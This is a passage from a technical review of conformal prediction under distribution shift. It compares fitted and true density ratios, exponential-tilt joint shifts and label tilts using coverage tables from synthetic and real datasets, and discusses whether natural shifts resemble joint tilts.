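| Fitted | Tilted | 81.4% | 1.22 |
| True | Original | 90.3% | 1.25 |
| True | Tilted | 90.3% | 1.20 |

The last two rows show that the fault lies in the estimated ratio, not in tilting the predictor. Replacing the fitted ratio with the true one raised coverage from 81.4% to 90.3%, while the learned predictor, calibration sample and test points stayed the same.

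With true weights, the coverage theorem holds for any score fixed in advance, so a badly tilted predictor can't cause undercoverage on its own. The undercoverage comes from errors in the weights, which, as with an estimated input ratio, matter only if they are related to the misses. Changing the predictor changes where the misses fall, and misses lower coverage more where the fitted weight is too low. On average, the fitted ratio misplaced 18.7% of the target's probability, so theory guaranteed only about 71% coverage for either predictor.

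The comparison doesn't show why the fit was poor. The source classifier, the penalty on the coefficients or the numerical optimiser could have caused it.

### Regression, and inputs that carry too little information

In the regression experiment, outcomes form a negative and a positive cluster. The input u controls the noise, and the input v helps predict which cluster an outcome belongs to. The strongest tilt uses the exponent u + 1.2 sign(y), which makes noisy inputs more common and raises the positive cluster's share of outcomes from 22% to 75%.

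| Weights | Predictor | Coverage | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original | 75.5% | 1.49 |
| Fitted, inputs only | Original | 81.5% | 1.73 |
| Fitted, joint | Original | 90.4% | 2.19 |
| Fitted, joint | Tilted | 89.9% | 1.53 |
| True, joint | Original | 90.1% | 2.17 |
| True, joint | Tilted | 90.2% | 1.54 |

Input weights recovered less than half of the lost coverage, while joint weights recovered all of it. Tilting the predictor made the sets about 30% shorter. The original predictor assigns low probability to positive outcomes, so the method has to widen the sets around both clusters to include enough of these outcomes.

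This is a favourable case, because the fitted model has the correct form and v is a good guide to the cluster. Choi then weakened the link between v and the cluster. A second estimator, the two-stage method, first estimates the change in u and then works out the share of positive outcomes from the average prediction on target inputs. Each cell gives coverage with the original predictor and then with the tilted one:

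| Link between v and the cluster | ExTRA | Two-stage method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full strength | 90.4%, 89.9% | 90.2%, 90.2% |
| Quarter strength | 81.9%, 73.0% | 90.4%, 87.4% |
| None | 72.7%, 49.3% | 70.5%, 58.8% |

With the true ratio, coverage stayed between 89.8% and 90.5% throughout. At quarter strength, the two-stage method did much better than ExTRA, so the inputs still contained useful information. With no link, the inputs contain no information about the change in cluster shares, so no estimator can recover it from them. Half of the 30 ExTRA fits got the direction of the change wrong.

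A good match to the target inputs can also hide a wrong model when the link is strong. If the exponent may include a term in v·sign(y), then

u + 1.2 sign(y) and u + (0.8 − 3v) sign(y)

produce exactly the same target inputs. Yet wherever one gives a positive outcome a probability of 90%, the other gives it 10%. The regression experiments avoid this ambiguity by leaving the extra term out of the fitted model. A user with unlabelled target data has no way to check whether that is justified.

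### Label tilts on real outcomes

Choi also tested pure label shifts on real data about chemical solubility, California house values and superconductor critical temperatures. Each trial set aside 1,500 records for training and treated the rest as the whole population. Choi drew calibration points uniformly from this population and test points with probabilities proportional to exp(β·y), both with replacement, so the density ratio is exact for that finite population.

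Instead of estimating one tilt, the main method takes a range of values of β from the user, builds a prediction set for each value and returns their union. It doesn't need to identify the shift, but the user has to choose a range that contains it. The true β in this table is −1.5, with outcomes in standard deviations, and the coverage target is 90%:

| Dataset | No correction | True β | Range −2 to 0 | Range −1 to 0 |
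| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solubility | 73.5% | 89.2% | 92.2% | 87.2% |
| House values | 71.6% | 87.1% | 90.9% | 83.6% |
| Superconductors | 75.4% | 89.3% | 93.8% | 89.2% |

The last column is the most useful test of the method, because its range excludes the true tilt. Coverage fell below 90% on all three datasets, though it stayed well above the uncorrected level. A drawback of the wider range is that its sets for solubility were 22% wider than those built with the true β.

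The coverage with the true β is slightly too low because these methods leave out the candidate's own weight to avoid infinite sets. Including it would have raised coverage by 2.5 points on solubility, 6.3 on house values and 0.4 on superconductors. Readers who assume that every "oracle" method has guaranteed coverage could mistake this shortfall for sampling error.

### Tilts of equal strength

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TAFFY*, use tilts to create training data. TAFFY is a model that predicts outcomes in a new table from labelled examples, without further training. Many of its synthetic training tasks mix data from several related environments, some of which come from three kinds of tilt:

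| Tilt | Weight | Stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | A random factor for each label | X given Y |
| Covariate | Falls with distance from a random point | Y given X |
| Class-conditional | Falls with distance from a different point for each label | The label shares |

Li and colleagues call the last kind "conditional shift" because it changes X given Y. Here the term means a change in Y given X, which the label tilt and the class-conditional tilt both generally produce. The class-conditional tilt normalises the weights separately within each label because a single normaliser would usually change the label shares as well.

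They adjust every tilt until its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original data is 0.1. For two equally common labels, this changes the shares to about 72% and 28%. For a linear tilt of a Gaussian input, it would move the mean by 0.45 standard deviations and retain 82% of the information. A benchmark could use the same rule to compare how well a method performs under covariate and conditional shifts of equal size, where both density ratios are known.

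### Whether natural shifts look like joint tilts

Joint tilts can test a method under a conditional shift. But the researcher still chooses the form of that shift, and a convenient form may not resemble the shifts that occur in practice.

In the earlier hospital example, the ratio was 0.53 for patients who live with someone and 2.4 for those who live alone. Among patients with the same age and diagnosis, the ratio for a given length of stay is an average of these two numbers, weighted by how many patients with that stay belong to each group. It therefore always stays between 0.53 and 2.4, whereas exp(b·y) grows without limit. To imitate this shift more closely, one could tilt on a recorded variable, such as living arrangements, then leave it out of the model's inputs but still use it to compute the oracle weights.

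A label tilt can also lose its simple form through measurement. Many instruments record every value below a detection limit as the limit itself. If the underlying quantity follows a label tilt, the correct weight for a reading at the limit is an average over all the values it could represent. As Choi explains in *Conformal Bayes for Two-Sided Censored Gaussian Regression Under Label Shift* (2026), a single weight for all such readings is then generally only an approximation.

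Testing whether joint tilts resemble natural shifts requires outcomes from both the source and the target. The census data that Zeng and colleagues used include outcomes for every state. Under a joint tilt, the log odds that a record comes from the target rather than the source are linear in x and t(x,y), so a researcher could estimate the tilt with a logistic regression on both. If the form is right, a more flexible classifier should be unable to distinguish held-out target records from source records weighted by the fitted ratio. The same features t should also work for pairs of states that were not used to choose them.

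*Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* includes a weaker test on two natural shifts, with tilts fitted from target inputs alone. The first shift is drift in gas sensor readings over time. In the last two batches, joint weights alone gave coverage of 91.1% and 91.3%, but also tilting the predictor with the same fitted ratio reduced coverage to 74.0% and 83.0%. A correct ratio would have given at least 90% on average with either predictor, so the fitted tilt was probably wrong in both batches, even though coverage with joint weights alone was above 90%.

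The second shift is between US regions in crime data from 1,994 communities. Joint weights improved coverage in the West and South, but every method fell short of 90% in the South. Neither result rules out joint tilts in general, because the experiments used few features and kept the coefficients small. The true ratio is unknown, so it is impossible to tell whether a tilt was fitted poorly or had the wrong form.

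*A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning* (2021) provides more encouraging evidence. It models the change in Y given X as a linear adjustment, which is the form a joint tilt takes on the log-odds scale for a yes-or-no outcome. The paper tested this on data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, using a classifier trained on people of European ancestry to predict ten-year mortality for people of Asian ancestry. The adjustment improved accuracy over standard baselines with both logistic regression and random forests. This suggests that it captured part of a real difference between the groups, but accuracy can improve even when much of the difference has another form.
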